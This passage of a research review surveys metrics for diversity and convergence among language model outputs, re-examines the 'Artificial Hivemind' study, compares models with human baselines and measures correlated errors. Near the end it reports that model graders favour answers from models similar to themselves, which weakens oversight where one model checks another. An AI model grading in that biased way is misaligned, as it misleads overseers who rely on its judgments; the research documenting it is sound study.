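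The Vendi Score can be used to separate diversity within models from diversity between them. Its logarithm is an entropy, and for embeddings with equal samples from each model, the pooled entropy is never below the models' average, so the difference can serve as the between-model part. Pooled effective rank, however, can fall below the models' average. Suppose two models each scatter their answers slightly, in ten directions, around centres that lie far apart. Most of the pooled spread then lies along the line between the centres, so the effective rank falls towards 1, and adding a very different model makes the pool look less diverse. Effective rank also depends on sample size, because 50 answers can have an effective rank of at most 49. A pool of 750 answers will tend to score higher than any one model's 50 even if all the models are identical.

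Compression offers another direct comparison between models. A file compressor stores a repeated passage as a reference to its earlier occurrence, so two texts with shared passages take less space together than apart. Suppose the two texts take up $S$ and $L$ bytes when compressed separately, where $S$ is the smaller figure, and $J$ bytes when joined and compressed together. The normalized compression distance (NCD) is then

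$$\text{NCD} = \frac{J-S}{L}.$$

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, computed this compression distance for 38 models on 100 open-ended prompts. To exclude the effect of character frequencies, they also scrambled the bytes of every answer and removed the part of the distance that was predictable from the scrambled versions. They then checked whether models that were far apart made different mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. With ability held fixed, models farther apart in compression distance tended to share fewer errors (rank correlation −0.148). For embedding distance, the correlation was −0.019, with an interval that included zero.

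The relation is weak, but it suggests that embedding distance misses some differences that matter when one model has to catch another's errors. Compression is a poor measure of how varied ideas are. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, a diversity score based on a standard compressor had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with human judgments, the lowest of any metric they tried.

### Testing the metrics against human readers

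Qiu, Hu and colleagues ran a more detailed human study for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They selected 90 pairs of answers to the same open-ended prompts, covering a wide range of embedding similarity, and edited some of them to vary headings, bullet points and stock phrases without changing the content. Eight annotators took part, and three rated each pair. They first scored each pair from 1 to 5 for overall similarity, then a day later rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form.

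The overall ratings depended mostly on meaning, but form also had an independent effect. The table shows the rank correlation between several metrics and the ratings, where 1 means that the metric and the ratings produce the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Metric | Judged meaning | Judged form |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity of whole answers | 0.417 | 0.140 |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.606 | 0.263 |
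| BLEU | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| Whether both answers use lists, or neither does | 0.161 | 0.590 |

Sentence-level matching finds each sentence's closest counterpart in the other answer, averages these similarities in both directions and combines the two averages. It uses the same embedding model as the whole-answer score, so the improvement comes from comparing smaller pieces. A whole-answer score can miss differences between answers. In one pair about graph theory, one answer correctly said that the end points of a linear graph have a single connection, while the other said that every point has two, which contradicted its own example. The pair's cosine similarity was 0.852, but the annotators gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 for form.

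The ranking of the metrics is less certain than it appears in the table. The 95% interval for the correlation between embedding similarity and meaning runs from 0.22 to 0.59, which overlaps the interval for sentence matching, 0.46 to 0.72. The annotators also agreed only weakly about meaning, which limits how closely any metric can track their average rating. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.329 for meaning and 0.606 for form. The finding that embeddings are almost unrelated to form is easier to accept, because the annotators agreed fairly well about form and the correlation was still only 0.140.

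Jain and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.78, between embedding distance and human judgments of whether two answers were meaningfully different. Their 105 pairs were probably easier to judge, because some came from ordinary repeated sampling and others from prompts that explicitly asked for a different answer. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, left out the most and least similar pairs. Embeddings may separate near-duplicates from deliberate alternatives quite well but rank the cases in between poorly.

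### A normalized score and its reference point

A distance of 0.2 in embeddings and a difference of 1,500 characters in length have no common scale. To compare all 25 of their metrics, Qiu and colleagues place the average distance between models, $D_{\text{inter}}$, between two reference points:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average distance between random pairs of answers drawn across all prompts and models. $N$ is 1 if different models' answers to the same prompt are no further apart than repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

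| Metric | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Stock opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the 18 models say similar things in different words. The models look nearly interchangeable when compared by embeddings, but they differ considerably in wording. They differ most in whether they open with "Great question!" or close with an offer of further help.

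This result depends heavily on using random pairs as the reference. Most of these pairs answer different prompts, and a change of topic moves an embedding much further than a change of model does. If the reference were instead two different ideas in reply to the same prompt, which are about 0.3 apart in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, $N$ for embeddings would fall from 0.905 to about 0.62. The 0.62 is only an illustration, because the two papers used different embedding models.

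The low scores for stock phrases have a similar explanation. If a habit depends only on the model and never on the prompt, random pairs differ almost as much as pairs from different models, with a small gap because one random pair in 18 comes from the same model. $N$ is then −1/17, or about −0.06, whether the models differ a lot or a little in this habit. A score near 0.1 therefore mainly shows that stock phrases depend little on the prompt.

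The raw distances are more informative. In 32% of pairs of answers from different models, one answer had a stock opening and the other did not, compared with 7% of pairs from the same model. Qiu and colleagues treat $N$ only as a relative ranking and report the raw distances alongside it. They also point out that $N$ can change because individual models have become more repetitive, even if the distance between models stays the same.

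### Holding quality fixed

Random strings of characters would score very well on most of these metrics. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only answers that meet a standard of quality. Their effective semantic diversity is

$$\frac{\text{number of different meanings among the valid answers}}{K},$$

where $K$ includes the invalid answers. They tested it mainly on computer programs, where validity and meaning have exact definitions. Each of 108 prompts described an input format and asked for any function that could process it, and each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if their results always matched.

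Base models were more diverse than models trained on human preferences when diversity was measured by embedding distance. They were less diverse when it was measured by effective semantic diversity, because so many of their programs failed to run.

But this measure can rise even when a model's working programs become less varied. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. Four of the base model's programs work, and all 4 behave differently. The tuned model has 28 working programs, which show 14 different behaviours. The tuned model scores 0.44 and the base model 0.125, although half of the tuned model's working programs are redundant. Shypula and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but they produced enough additional working programs to outweigh the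 loss. The measure is useful to a developer who pays for each sample and wants many different working programs, but within-model collapse concerns the variety among the programs that work.

Quality-adjusted metrics can also count failures as diversity. Shypula and colleagues define a second version for programs that averages over pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that alternates between one working program and one that crashes would score about 0.5, while one that always gives the same working program would score 0.

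Karouzos and colleagues handle the problem by measuring embedding distance among all answers and then among only the correct ones. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% of the apparent loss of diversity after post-training remained among correct answers. The rest came from the disappearance of wrong programs, which is desirable. On instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required format, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers.

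Poor answers also distort comparisons between models, because a weak model's nonsense differs from everything else and can hide real convergence. Qiu and colleagues discarded answers that were irrelevant, incomplete or full of stray material before computing any distances. This removed less than 4% of the answers from most post-trained models, but up to 24% from a base model.

### How much variety a task calls for

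More variety is not always better, even among good answers. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight categories, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference. A question with one correct answer needs no variety. Answers to a mathematics problem may use different methods but should reach the same result. Stories should differ in plot, genre or setting, and advice should differ in point of view.

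To test these definitions, the researchers asked 22 people to label 105 pairs of answers as "same" or "different". Half the people received the definition for the relevant category, and the other half used their own sense of a meaningful difference. The two groups' majority labels correlated at 0.90, so the definitions are close to people's own judgments. Language models that received the definitions matched the unguided labels with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance, 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. The study left out mathematics problems and gave the models the correct category in advance. Outside this test, a system must first identify the category of a request. Commercial models did this correctly about 85% of the time, and smaller open models about half the time.

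A diversity metric that ignores the category of question can reward errors. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or gave models general instructions to be diverse, the models gave about two different answers in five attempts at a question with only one correct answer. At least one of the two must be wrong, but the extra answer would improve a score that counts distinct answers. Measuring agreement between models on such questions requires correcting for chance and for accuracy.

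The table takes each metric as researchers usually apply it, to answers of acceptable quality on a task where variety is welcome.

| Metric | Failure detected | Failure missed |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n and EAD | One model repeats its wording | One model repeats an idea in new words; all convergence, unless researchers pool and split the samples |
| Self-BLEU | One model reuses phrases | Repeated ideas in new words; all convergence, unless researchers pool and split the samples |
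| Mean embedding distance | Answers from one model or several are close in topic and general meaning | Shared ideas that sit among different details; shared layout and stock phrases |
| Contradiction score (NLI) | Answers all take the same position | Repetition hidden by errors or incoherence; compatible answers that share an idea |
| Vendi Score | One model's answers cluster tightly | Convergence, unless researchers pool and split the samples; the actual number of ideas |
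| Effective rank | One model's answers vary in only a few directions | Tight clustering with small differences in many directions; convergence |
| Count of functionally distinct answers | One model offers few real alternatives | One answer dominates and the rest are rare; convergence, unless researchers compare groups across models |
| Sentence-level matching | Answers from one model or several make the same specific points | Shared form |
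| Normalized score $N$ | Switching models adds little beyond asking again | Within-model collapse; convergence in habits that do not depend on the prompt |

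## The evidence from open-ended prompts

The best-known evidence that both failures are widespread comes from Jiang and colleagues, whose paper won a Best Paper Award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025, according to the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2026). In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the paper and concluded that the published evidence does not establish an Artificial Hivemind, but did not rule one out. They based part of their analysis on the original answers of 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues shared with them.

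### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues searched a public collection of ChatGPT conversations for requests with no single correct answer and kept 26,000. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these prompts, and the main analysis covers 25 of those models. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The researchers compared the answers using cosine similarity between embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model.

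In 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some pairs of models returned answers that matched character for character. For comparison, answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

The abstract presents similarity between models as the stronger of the two effects, and other researchers have repeated this. The averages can't support that claim, because answers from the same model must on average be at least as similar as answers from different models, for the reason given in the section on splitting variety. Answers from two models can be more similar to each other than one model's own answers are, if the other model is very repetitive, but they can't be more similar than both models' own answers are. Convergence may still be the more surprising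 result, since different companies trained the models.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs, and the raters often disagreed about which answer was better. Automatic scorers, including the reward models that developers use in preference optimization, correlated less well with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality or the raters disagreed. Part of that drop is a statistical effect, because leaving out the best and worst answers tends to weaken a correlation. But the result suggests how training might narrow a model's output, because a scorer that favours one of several equally good answers would reward the model for giving only that one. The ratings don't show how much this happens in practice.

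### One dominant metaphor and a tail

In the study's most famous example, the prompt about time, Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers of 25 models "form just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They based this on a two-dimensional plot made with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Schaeffer and colleagues found that those two directions account for only about 18% of the variance in the 43 models' original answers, so the plot leaves out most of the differences between answers.

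They then ran three clustering algorithms on the same answers and got 42, 5 and 4 clusters. With coarser settings, two of the algorithms produced two clusters each. Counts that vary this much are weak evidence of how many ideas the answers contain.

Labels made without embeddings are better evidence. Claude Fable 5 read all the original answers, plus 750 more from 15 newer models, and recorded everything each answer compared time to.

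| | 15 recent models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 750 | 2,150 |
| Answers that mention a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Answers that mention weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Second most common comparison | Sculptor, 18.4% | Thief, 4.5% |
| River's share of answers with only one metaphor | 85.1% | 92.0% |

An answer can contain several metaphors, so the shares don't add up to 100%. The labels for rivers seem reliable. When a second language model instance labelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first labels, the two instances agreed in 100 and 98 cases, respectively, on whether a river was present.

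One metaphor thus dominates, and weaving is among the many rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if the models already produce alternatives under the ordinary prompt, people might get more of them by prompting differently, without any retraining.

The tail shows less variety than it appears to, however, because much of it comes from answers that listed several metaphors instead of committing to one. Of the 750 recent answers, 132 were lists of this kind, and 26 of the 37 different metaphors occurred only in them. Five of the 15 models wrote all 132. In the original set, one model that answered with brainstorming lists supplied more than a third of all the recorded metaphors. Among recent answers that committed to one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, below the 2 that two equal clusters would give. The corrected description therefore makes the answers look, if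 anything, more concentrated than the original one did.

The pooled share is also high enough to show that the models have converged on this prompt, in the sense that most of them favour the same metaphor. A model that used a river in fewer than half of its 50 answers would have given at least 26 answers without one. Only 210 of the original 2,150 answers lack a river, so at most eight of the 43 models can have used it that rarely, and the other 35 or more used it at least half the time. By the same reasoning, so did at least 10 of the 15 recent models.

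River metaphors can make different points, such as that time can't be stopped or that it wears things down. By the labels, the recent models used a river to make 49 distinct points, with an effective number of about 15. The answers are therefore repetitive for a reader who wants a fresh image, but they offer some variety in what the image conveys.

The topic of time was also a favourable example for the hivemind claim, since it was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, describing the clusters more cautiously as regions of the two-dimensional picture.

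### A stricter baseline for similarity

Almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt would score above 0.11, the typical similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, because they share a topic, a language and usually a format. Comparison with that baseline therefore makes a similarity of 0.8 look extreme. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a baseline of paired answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72.

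The study identified different ideas in two ways. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 assigned each answer to a core idea. For 50 prompts, the study used clusters of embeddings. This second method is partly circular because the clusters come from the same vectors as the similarity scores. The table compares the results with the figures Jiang and colleagues reported for answers to the same prompt.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
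|---|---|---|
| All pairs, from Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, according to the labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to the clusters | 61% | 32% |

The figures for all pairs come from a test with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and they were at least as high under ordinary sampling. A score above 0.8 is weak evidence that two particular answers share an idea, because some pairs with different ideas also score that high. Even so, ordinary pairs score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the stricter baseline explains only part of the similarity.

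That excess gives a rough minimum for how often the answers share an idea. Suppose a fraction $f$ of all pairs do, and that every one of those pairs scores above 0.8. If 20% of the remaining pairs also score above 0.8, then

$$f + 0.20\,(1-f) \ge 0.612,$$

so $f$ is at least 0.52. With 32% in place of 20%, it is at least 0.43. These minimums assume that the figures are comparable even though the prompts and sampling methods differed. On that assumption, about half of the pairs or more expressed the same idea.

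The right baseline also varies by prompt. Measured using the clusters, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another. A single threshold of 0.8 would miss shared ideas on the first prompt and routinely count different ideas as shared on the second.

The stricter baseline could be too strict. Schaeffer and colleagues measured it on answers from language models, so any writing style the models share raises it, and some real similarity then counts as normal. Style alone contributes almost nothing when the topics differ, since answers to two unrelated prompts score 0.111 when they come from one model and 0.109 when they come from two. Only human answers to these prompts could show whether style contributes more when the topic is the same. The revised Hivemind paper acknowledges that unrelated prompts are not a matched baseline.

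Across the 15 recent models and 12 topics, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original study. The newer models showed no sign of having become less repetitive by this measure.

### Eight models among the fifty closest answers

Jiang and colleagues measured convergence in a second way. For each prompt, they pooled the 1,250 answers from the 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar to one another and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. They reasoned that if each model gave its own distinct kind of answer, all 50 would have come from one model.

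They gave no figure for the opposite extreme, in which the 50 answers are drawn at random. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that such a draw would leave out any given model with a probability of about 0.125, so it would contain about 22 of the 25 models ($25 \times 0.875$). The observed count of eight is closer to 1 than to 22.

Schaeffer and colleagues call the 22 a rough guide because the most similar answers are not a random draw. But it is the correct expectation for interchangeable models. If all 25 had the same distribution of answers, the text of an answer would give no information about which model wrote it, so any 50 answers chosen by their text would come from about 22 models on average. A count of eight therefore shows that the models are not interchangeable, at least in the wording and style that embeddings capture.

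The count doesn't show how similar the models are to one another, because it also depends on how much each model repeats itself. One model that gave the same answer 50 times could fill the whole set and reduce the count to 1, even if the other 24 models were identical. A useful comparison would be the count for 25 people who each answered 50 times, but nobody has measured it.

### How much of the variety lies between models

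Schaeffer and colleagues also published the averages needed to split the variety of the answers in their study into a part within models and a part between models. Measured by Rao's quadratic entropy, the average variety within a model was 0.191, and the variety of the pooled answers was 0.341. The two parts add up exactly to the total, so the part between models is 0.150, or 44%.

The same averages determine how similar answers from different models were. Two random draws from the pool have an average similarity of $1-0.341$, or 0.659. They come from the same model one time in 15, and then their average similarity is $1-0.191$, or 0.809, counting cases where both draws pick the same answer. The average similarity $x$ for different models must therefore satisfy

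$$0.659 = \tfrac{1}{15}(0.809) + \tfrac{14}{15}\,x,$$

which gives 0.648. This is well below the range of 0.71 to 0.82 in the original study. The re-examination thus reproduced the figure for repetition within models but not the one for likeness between them. The prompts and models both differed, so this is no contradiction, but it does mean that the evidence for convergence is less stable.

As a check, the table shows the same calculation for the average similarities in two studies from earlier sections, the multilingual study by Davey and colleagues and the comparison of 18 models by Qiu and colleagues.

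| Study | Models | Same model | Different models | Share of variety between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 15 | 0.805 | 0.648 | 44% |
| Davey and colleagues | 23 | 0.857 | 0.750 | 43% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 18 | 0.899 | 0.824 | 41% |

The shares are close even though the studies used different prompts, models and embedding models. In each study, the panel's pooled answers were 1.7 to 1.8 times as varied as those of a typical single model.

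The embeddings may exaggerate how much variety a person gains by consulting several models. On the prompt about time, the variety was 0.144 within models and 0.301 in the pool, so 52% of the pooled variety lay between models. Yet four in five of those answers mentioned a river, so much of the difference between the models probably lies in something other than the choice of metaphor.

Style is one possible explanation, because a model's fixed habits, such as the stock phrases Qiu and colleagues found, count almost entirely as variety between models.

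Menus of metaphors have a similar effect. Three of the four Google models answered the time prompt with a menu in 82% to 86% of cases, and none of the five OpenAI models ever did. Schaeffer and colleagues don't report the average similarity between answers from those three Google models and answers from the other twelve models. If we assume it is 0.6, and that the models in each group share their own centre, this difference in format would account for about half of the variety between models on that prompt.

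The panel covers only three companies, which may bias the estimate in the other direction, since models from more companies might differ more. Applying the entropy split to each model's labelled metaphors would give a better estimate. Schaeffer and colleagues have the labels but report them only for all models combined.

### Comparisons with people

Schaeffer and colleagues trace the comparison of time to a river back to Heraclitus and point out that a preference for it could be a defect of the models or a faithful reflection of how people write. Telling which requires human answers to the same prompt. They tried to collect some for three prompts through a crowdsourcing site, but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions and discarded them.

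The natural baseline for convergence across models is how similar different people's answers are. Davey and colleagues made this comparison on their own prompts and found that people's answers were less alike than models' answers, though the human answers were much shorter. The right baseline for collapse within a model is less clear, because a person who writes fifty metaphors in a row remembers the earlier ones, while a model writes each one without seeing the others.

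Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, avoided some of the problems with length and format by using standard creativity tests. They compared seven models from seven developers with 102 people. The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a fork. Forward Flow asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. For each test, Wenger and Kenett embedded each participant's complete response and measured the average cosine distance between different participants' responses.

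| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses Task | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On all three tests, the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. Individually, the models were about as original as people, with average scores slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on the third. Readers therefore cannot tell from a single impressive answer how many other models would give a similar one.

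Format explains only part of the gap. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word answers to the Alternative Uses Task, the distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halves the difference. The gap was also smaller on the Divergent Association Task, which fixes the number and type of words, than on the other two tests. The human answers seem sound, since they were about as varied as answers that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were in common use.

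The models date from 2024. The study compares outputs only between different models, so it can't show how much of the models' similarity comes from repetition within each one. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), appeared in *PNAS Nexus*.

Models' answers often vary less than people's, but not on every question. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers that the law leaves to judgment, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Each model answered 20 times. The comparison uses only the people who gave a reasonable figure, about half of them, and leaves out those who gave an ideal one. The spread of the models' pooled answers differed significantly from the spread of people's answers on 20 of the 25 questions, and was usually smaller. On the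 landlord question, most models answered 24 hours.

Patel and colleagues also report the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of an answer from the median, for 22 of the questions. It was smaller for models than for people on 13 questions, larger on 5 and equal on 4. Asked how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation, people typically differed from their median of 10 days by 8 days, while models differed from their median of 90 days by 60. These figures pool all the models' answers, so they don't show whether a narrow spread comes from each model repeating itself, from models agreeing with each other, or from both. With 20 answers per model, the researchers could separate the two causes.

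In all of these studies, people answered because a researcher asked them to. Nakayashiki and Watanabe wanted a human baseline from people who had received no instructions. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) uses 2,523 sets of passages that readers of 120 web documents had highlighted for their own purposes on Glasp, a highlighting service that the researchers' company runs. The researchers asked 18 models to rank each document's sentences by importance and kept the top fifth.

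Readers and models both tend to choose sentences in certain positions, so some overlap is to be expected. To estimate it, the researchers replaced each chosen sentence at random with one of similar length from a similar place in the document. Their measure is

$$\text{excess agreement} = \frac{\text{shared sentences} - \text{expected shared sentences}}{\text{sentences chosen by each}}.$$

| Pair | Excess agreement |
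|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| Two small models (median) | 0.041 |
| Two models of any kind (median) | 0.093 |
| GPT-4o, asked twice | 0.101 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4, asked twice | 0.272 |

The study measures agreement within and between models on the same scale, so loss of variety within a model can be compared directly with convergence across models. GPT-5.4's answers agreed with those of a rival company's model three-quarters as much as they agreed with each other. A GPT-5.4 user who switched to Claude Opus 5 would get little more variety than by asking GPT-5.4 again. Small models were no more alike than readers were, so not all language models converge.

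The size of the gap depends on how the highlights are selected. Each model's set contains its top choices, but readers don't rank their highlights, so when a reader had marked too many, Nakayashiki and Watanabe selected some at random. When they also selected the models' choices at random, the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, which is still three times the agreement between readers.

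The models also shared a goal, while each reader had their own. The researchers asked a model to predict what a reader would highlight instead of ranking sentences by importance. Its new choices matched its earlier ones only 39% as well as two sets made with the same instruction matched each other. When the researchers reworded the instruction but kept the goal, the figure was 91%. The shared goal may therefore explain a good part of the agreement between models, and nobody can give the readers a matching instruction now that they have already highlighted their text.

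The highlights also help test whether models agree with each other because they choose human favourites. A model that always chose what most readers choose would agree perfectly with any other model that did the same, and it would agree with individual readers about as well as the readers' own consensus does. That consensus scored 0.056. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 18 models, scored 0.047, but the median model scored only 0.021. Convergence on human favourites therefore remains a plausible explanation for the best models. Typical models agree on something else, which the researchers could not identify. The sentences that only models chose were about 20 characters longer than those that only readers chose, and they came earlier in the document. But among sentences of similar length and position, the researchers found no reliable difference in vocabulary or punctuation.

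The larger worry behind the term "hivemind" is that people who use language models will start to produce similar work themselves, which none of these comparisons tests. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies of people who created something with AI, found a small effect: their work was more alike than the work of people without AI by 0.334 standard deviations. In Wenger and Kenett's tests, models' responses were more alike than people's by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. The two kinds of study measure different things, but the contrast suggests that people who work with a model keep much of the variety that the models lack.

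## Measuring agreement on questions with a right answer

When a question has a right answer, models ought to agree on it. Two models that are each right 80% of the time will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 64% of questions ($0.8 \times 0.8$) and both wrong on 4% ($0.2 \times 0.2$). If every question has only two possible answers, two wrong models must have given the same answer, so the expected agreement is

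$$p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)=0.64+0.04=0.68.$$

The formula gives 0.50 for two models that are right half the time and 0.82 for two that are right 90% of the time. Raw agreement therefore rises as models improve, whether or not they have converged.

Error consistency corrects for this. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that the formula predicts, then

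$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The result is 0 for models that agree as often as chance predicts, 1 for models that always get the same questions right and wrong, and negative for models that tend to fail on different questions.

### Repetition without shared errors

A model can give the same answer every time without sharing any other model's errors. The table shows four pairs of models answering two-option questions. Each model is right 80% of the time overall, so the chance formula gives an expected agreement of 68% for every pair.

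| The two models | One model agrees with itself | The models agree with each other | If one is wrong, the other is too | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, errors on different questions | 100% | 60% | 0% | −0.25 |
| Fixed answers, errors on the same questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| An 80% chance of being right on every question | 68% | 68% | 20% | 0 |
| Always right on the easy half, right 60% of the time on the hard half | 76% | 76% | 40% | 0.25 |

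Each model in the top row gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, but the two models never make the same mistake. Asking the same model again would therefore reveal none of its errors. The two models' answers would differ whenever either was wrong, though the person asking would still have to work out which answer was right.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) draws a similar distinction for training classifiers. Several classifiers trained on one dataset may all reject the same qualified applicant because the data contain nobody like that person. Retraining on the same data with new random choices then helps little. If the rejection instead came from an unlucky random choice during training, another run may well avoid it. If the applicant's group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people misses the group 37% of the time,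 and a sample of 500 misses it 0.7% of the time.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

Kim and colleagues exclude agreement on correct answers by looking only at questions that both models got wrong and counting how often their wrong answers match. They used results for 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and for 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a Hugging Face leaderboard.

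If models picked among the wrong options at random, their errors would match a third of the time on HELM and 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face. The actual averages were 60% and 42.3%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate which features of a pair of models were associated with matching errors. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate and a shared base architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also matched more often. They estimated that, with these features held fixed, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match about 5 points more often than two average models on Hugging Face, and 13.5 points more often on HELM. A shared developer added only 2.2 points on HELM. So if someone picks the best model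 from each of two companies, the models' errors may be less independent than they would expect from different developers.

Some of the models may not be separate. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

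The random baseline is too low, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all errors and the other two attract 15% each. Two models that err independently will then match 53.5% of the time, which is most of the way from the baseline of a third to 60%. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise agreement, because accurate models would all give the true answer and the test would count them as making the same error. This could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy, since questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of the counted errors when a model makes few real ones.

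### Agreement weighted by probability

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts error consistency to correct two weaknesses. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways would score a perfect 1. It also ignores how confident the models are. A model that gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 is nearly the same as one that gives them 0.49 and 0.51, but their top answers differ.

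Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), has the same form as $k$ but a different definition of agreement. For each question, observed agreement is the probability that one answer drawn from each model would match, $\sum_i p_{1,i}\,p_{2,i}$, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average over all questions. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and every question has $n$ options, then

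$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}.$$

For two models that each score 80% on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.653. Dividing by $n-1$, the number of wrong options, assumes that a model that answers incorrectly is equally likely to choose any of them. Kim and colleagues' baseline makes the same assumption.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so a shared developer can't explain the results. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and in all 14 subjects of one of them. The comparison doesn't separate accuracy from size, since more accurate models also tend to be larger. A measure based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, which doesn't adjust for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

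Like a raw match rate, CAPA can rise simply because individual models become more repetitive. For example, two identical models might answer two-option questions, always giving one option a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. If the more probable option is right on half the questions, their CAPA is only 0.04. If training raises the higher probability to 0.9 without changing which option is more probable on any question, CAPA rises to 0.64.

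Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers. CAPA was 0.042 between the base versions and 0.173 between the instruction-tuned versions. Part of this increase may come from sharper probabilities, because they also found that instruction-tuned models were overconfident while base models were well calibrated. Their finding that CAPA rises with accuracy is more secure, because it also held when they treated each model's top answer as certain.

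Correlated errors weaken any system in which one model checks another, because the checking model tends to approve mistakes it would make itself. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlations between marks and similarity were 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy.

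### Forecasts and their shared outcome

Forecasts offer another way to compare errors, since a probability can be too high or too low by any amount. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Spiro concluded that the three models act as a "single oracle with noise".

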